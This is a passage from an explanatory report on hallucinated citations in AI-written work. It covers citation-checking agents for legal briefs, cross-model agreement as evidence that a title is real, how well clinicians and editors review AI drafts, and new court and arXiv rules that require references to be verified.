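| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% | About 20 |

GPT-5 found the most errors, but about three in five of its flags were wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running its models as agents, raised far fewer false alarms but missed more than a third of the errors. A law firm that will look up every flag before filing might prefer GPT-5, while a court clerk with hundreds of briefs to screen might prefer Claude Code. Errors are much rarer in a typical brief, so either system would raise more false alarms there for each error it found.

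A few of the apparent false alarms were real citation mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs. The agents found more than ten of these, including one where a lawyer had written volume 216 instead of 276.

When run as an agent, GPT-5 found 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the false accounts of decisions, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor result on page numbers to closed databases. US judgments are public, but their official page numbers are often available only through Westlaw or LexisNexis, which charge for access. Of the judgments the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers.

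Models also raised false alarms because CourtListener had no record of 132 genuine citations in the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, while GPT-5 flagged only 25.0%, partly because it looked for other evidence. A person without a subscription also has difficulty confirming citations missing from CourtListener. In Canada, the free database CanLII covers all the country's courts, and one tribunal told a litigant that "a simple search on CanLII" would show whether a case exists.

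Real briefs would probably be harder for these agents. Half of the test excerpts had at most two citations, and GPT-5 still reached its 30-step limit on 29.5% of them. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether free chatbots are becoming more reliable. They gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% were false for the early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best 2024 version of GPT-4o and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. In their blog post *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, they conclude that false citation rates in legal work are likely not improving for free and cheap models.

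The rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 is unlikely to be due to chance, but GPT-5.1 was still far better than GPT-3.5, and OpenAI has since released newer models. The result is compatible with the very low fabrication rates that Queen and Zou found for newer, leading models. The newer models supplied more citations per document and cited less famous cases, so someone checking a draft may have more work even if a smaller share of its citations are false.

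### Agreement between models

Another way to check a reference is to see whether several models produce it independently. Real articles leave traces in every model's training text, while an invented title is partly random and should vary between models. Naser compared the titles ten models gave for the same prompts.

| How many models named the title | Share that matched a real work |
|---|---|
| One | 16.5% |
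| Two | 87.4% |
| Three or more | 95.6% |

Elsewhere in the paper, Naser gives 91.8% for a threshold of three models, without explaining the difference. Repeating a prompt with a single model also helped identify real titles. Of the titles that appeared in at least two of three attempts, 88.9% were real, compared with 28.6% of those that appeared once.

Models can still agree on a wrong answer because developers train them on much of the same text. For example, several models could learn the wrong AugMix title from the papers that cite it. Models from the same company are especially similar. Of all the distinct titles GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano produced, 54% came from both models, compared with 15% to 25% for most pairs of models. Agreement between those two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between models from different companies.

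The method also discards real work, because about one in six of the titles that only one model named did exist. These are likely to include the obscure studies that a specialist report needs. Even if 95.6% of the references are real, a list of 50 would contain about two that match no real work. Agreement between models saves time when choosing which references to look up first, but a title search is better evidence and takes only a minute.

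A publisher that uses several models to look for errors can investigate anything that at least one of them flags. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

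Litvak did not count false alarms, which also add up when several systems' results are combined. The method does not always catch as much, either. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), combined reviews by different models caught only 56.7% of the errors planted in code and analysis.

### How well people check AI drafts

Much of the research on people reviewing AI drafts comes from medicine. *For the record*, a review of research on automatic note-taking, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, presumably meaning the share of notes with such errors. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Omissions may be particularly hard for clinicians to spot, as they were for the systems in Litvak's test.

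Review therefore helps a lot when a clinician can compare the draft with their memory of the appointment, but an editor can't check a report full of unfamiliar references that way.

Clinicians also seem to avoid the worst drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used software to count errors in 1,570 AI-drafted replies to patients. The 132 drafts that clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors, compared with 0.69 for the ones they discarded. Some subtle errors, such as failing to pass on a case that needed more urgent care, were 1.1 percentage points more common in the drafts they used, but that is a difference of only one or two messages and may be due to chance.

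AI drafts don't always save time once people have to review them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In real use, clinicians needed to edit nearly all the drafts, and measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt that their workload had fallen. According to Axios, double-checking can also use up the hours that AI saves in office work.

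*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which people over-relied on AI advice less often if they had to make their own decision first. Explanations from the AI sometimes increased over-reliance, but they reduced it when they made the answer easy to verify. An editor could similarly form their own view first by reading a source's abstract before the sentence that cites it.

People may also check less as errors become rarer. Older research summarised in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) found that people pay less attention to the parts of a job that a machine handles. There is little direct evidence about AI drafts. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, notes that researchers had not systematically tested whether clinicians become worse at catching errors as automation takes over more of the work.

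A reviewer who checks only a sample of references can find nothing wrong in several reports and conclude that checking is pointless, even though every report contained errors. If 25 of a report's 500 references are false, someone who looks up 20 at random has about a 35% chance of finding no false ones. If only five are false, the chance is about 81%.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) studied an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, that checked drafts by a smaller model. In one experiment, 30% of the drafts contained an error. When the researchers told the reviewer that only 3% did, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft. In another experiment, which used only defective drafts, the reviewer caught 32% of them with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. People may respond differently, but a manager who assures staff that a tool is 97% accurate could also lead them to check less.

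According to the reviewer's instructions, a lookup takes three minutes and a missed error loses ten hours. A full check of nine lookups takes 27 minutes, so it is worth doing if the chance of an error is above 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%. If a missed error lost 100 hours, the threshold would be 0.45%. One false reference in a government report can lead to a withdrawal or refund, so thorough checking makes sense even if errors are rare.

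In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 39 of the 94 researchers with usable answers (41.5%) admitted copying reference entries without checking them. Among the 75 who used AI tools, 13 (17.3%) had cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. Of the 30 who answered as peer reviewers, 80% had never suspected a fake reference in a submission.

Most respondents got their references from Google Scholar, so the 41.5% is not the share who copied references from a chatbot. The sample was small, and the true figure could be higher because people tend to overstate how careful they are. Almost all respondents (91.5%) thought authors were mainly responsible for accurate citations. If reviewers and publishers leave checking to authors, and many authors skip it, some references may never be checked.

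### Rules that require verification

In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court changed its rules so that anyone who signs a court filing vouches that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited" (*In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*). The rule took effect on 15 June and covers both lawyers and people representing themselves. After giving the signer a hearing, a judge may issue a reprimand, order payment of costs, strike out the document, dismiss the case or impose other penalties.

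The rule applies whether or not the signer used AI. Several local courts in Florida had required people to disclose AI use, and the Supreme Court barred such requirements when it introduced the new rule. Newfoundland's tender clause, by contrast, requires suppliers to disclose AI use but not to look up references. Florida's rule is easier to enforce because a judge can establish that a case does not exist without finding out how it got into the filing.

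Florida's new wording clearly covers the first two checks. It is less clear whether a real case with the right name and number counts as "accurately cited" if it does not support the lawyer's argument. An older part of the rule requires good grounds for the document as a whole but, unlike the new part, only to the best of the signer's knowledge.

Connecticut's judges now require lawyers and people representing themselves to independently verify all citations, authorities and evidence produced by generative AI, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. Violations can end a case. The rule is broader than Florida's because it covers evidence, but it applies only to AI output, so there may be disputes over whether someone used AI.

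Checking requirements vary outside the courts. After its faulty threat report, ENISA adopted a policy that requires a person to verify every public report, including the footnotes. Tay reports that the preprint site arXiv will ban authors for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check AI output. A hallucinated reference can count as such evidence. After the ban, arXiv will take an author's work only if a peer-reviewed journal or conference has already accepted it.

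A duty to verify is hard to meet without access to the sources. Liu and colleagues recommend free access to all US judgments, automatic screening when people file documents, and court guides that explain how to check a citation. They point to New Jersey's 2024 guide for people without lawyers, which does not mention AI.

There is little evidence so far that any of these rules reduce errors. A Florida appeals court recently found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*, but those filings may predate the rule. Judges have punished false citations since 2023 and cases keep appearing, although nobody knows how many there would have been without the penalties.

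In a March 2026 study described by Axios, service workers failed to check AI output mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. A signature may therefore make little difference if courts or managers never look at what people sign.

Researchers could evaluate Florida's rule fairly easily by checking every citation in a random sample of filings from before and after 15 June 2026, both in Florida and in a state that did not change its rules. If false citations fell more in Florida, that would be good evidence that the rule works.
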